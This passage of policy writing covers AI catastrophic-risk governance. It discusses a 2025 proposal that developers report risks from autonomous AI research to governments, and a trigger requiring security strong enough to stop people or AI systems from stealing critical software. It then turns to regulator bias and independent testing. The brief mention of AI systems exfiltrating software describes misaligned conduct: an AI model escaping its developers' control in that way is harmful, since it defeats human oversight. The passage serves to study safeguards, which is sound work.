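Labs also see the evidence first. A government can't act on a trigger if only employees of the company that would have to stop know the test result. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise when AI speeds up their research. It also proposes a trigger: if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible, developers should have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing their critical software.

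Governments have biases of their own. Farber notes that an agency that has approved similar projects for years without a disaster may start to treat the risk as negligible, and cites deep-water oil-rig blowouts as a danger that agencies failed to foresee. Voters also notice the cost of a licensing law, but not the catastrophe it prevents. A government should calculate its break-even probability from the loss to the public, and let an independent tester decide whether a trigger has been met.
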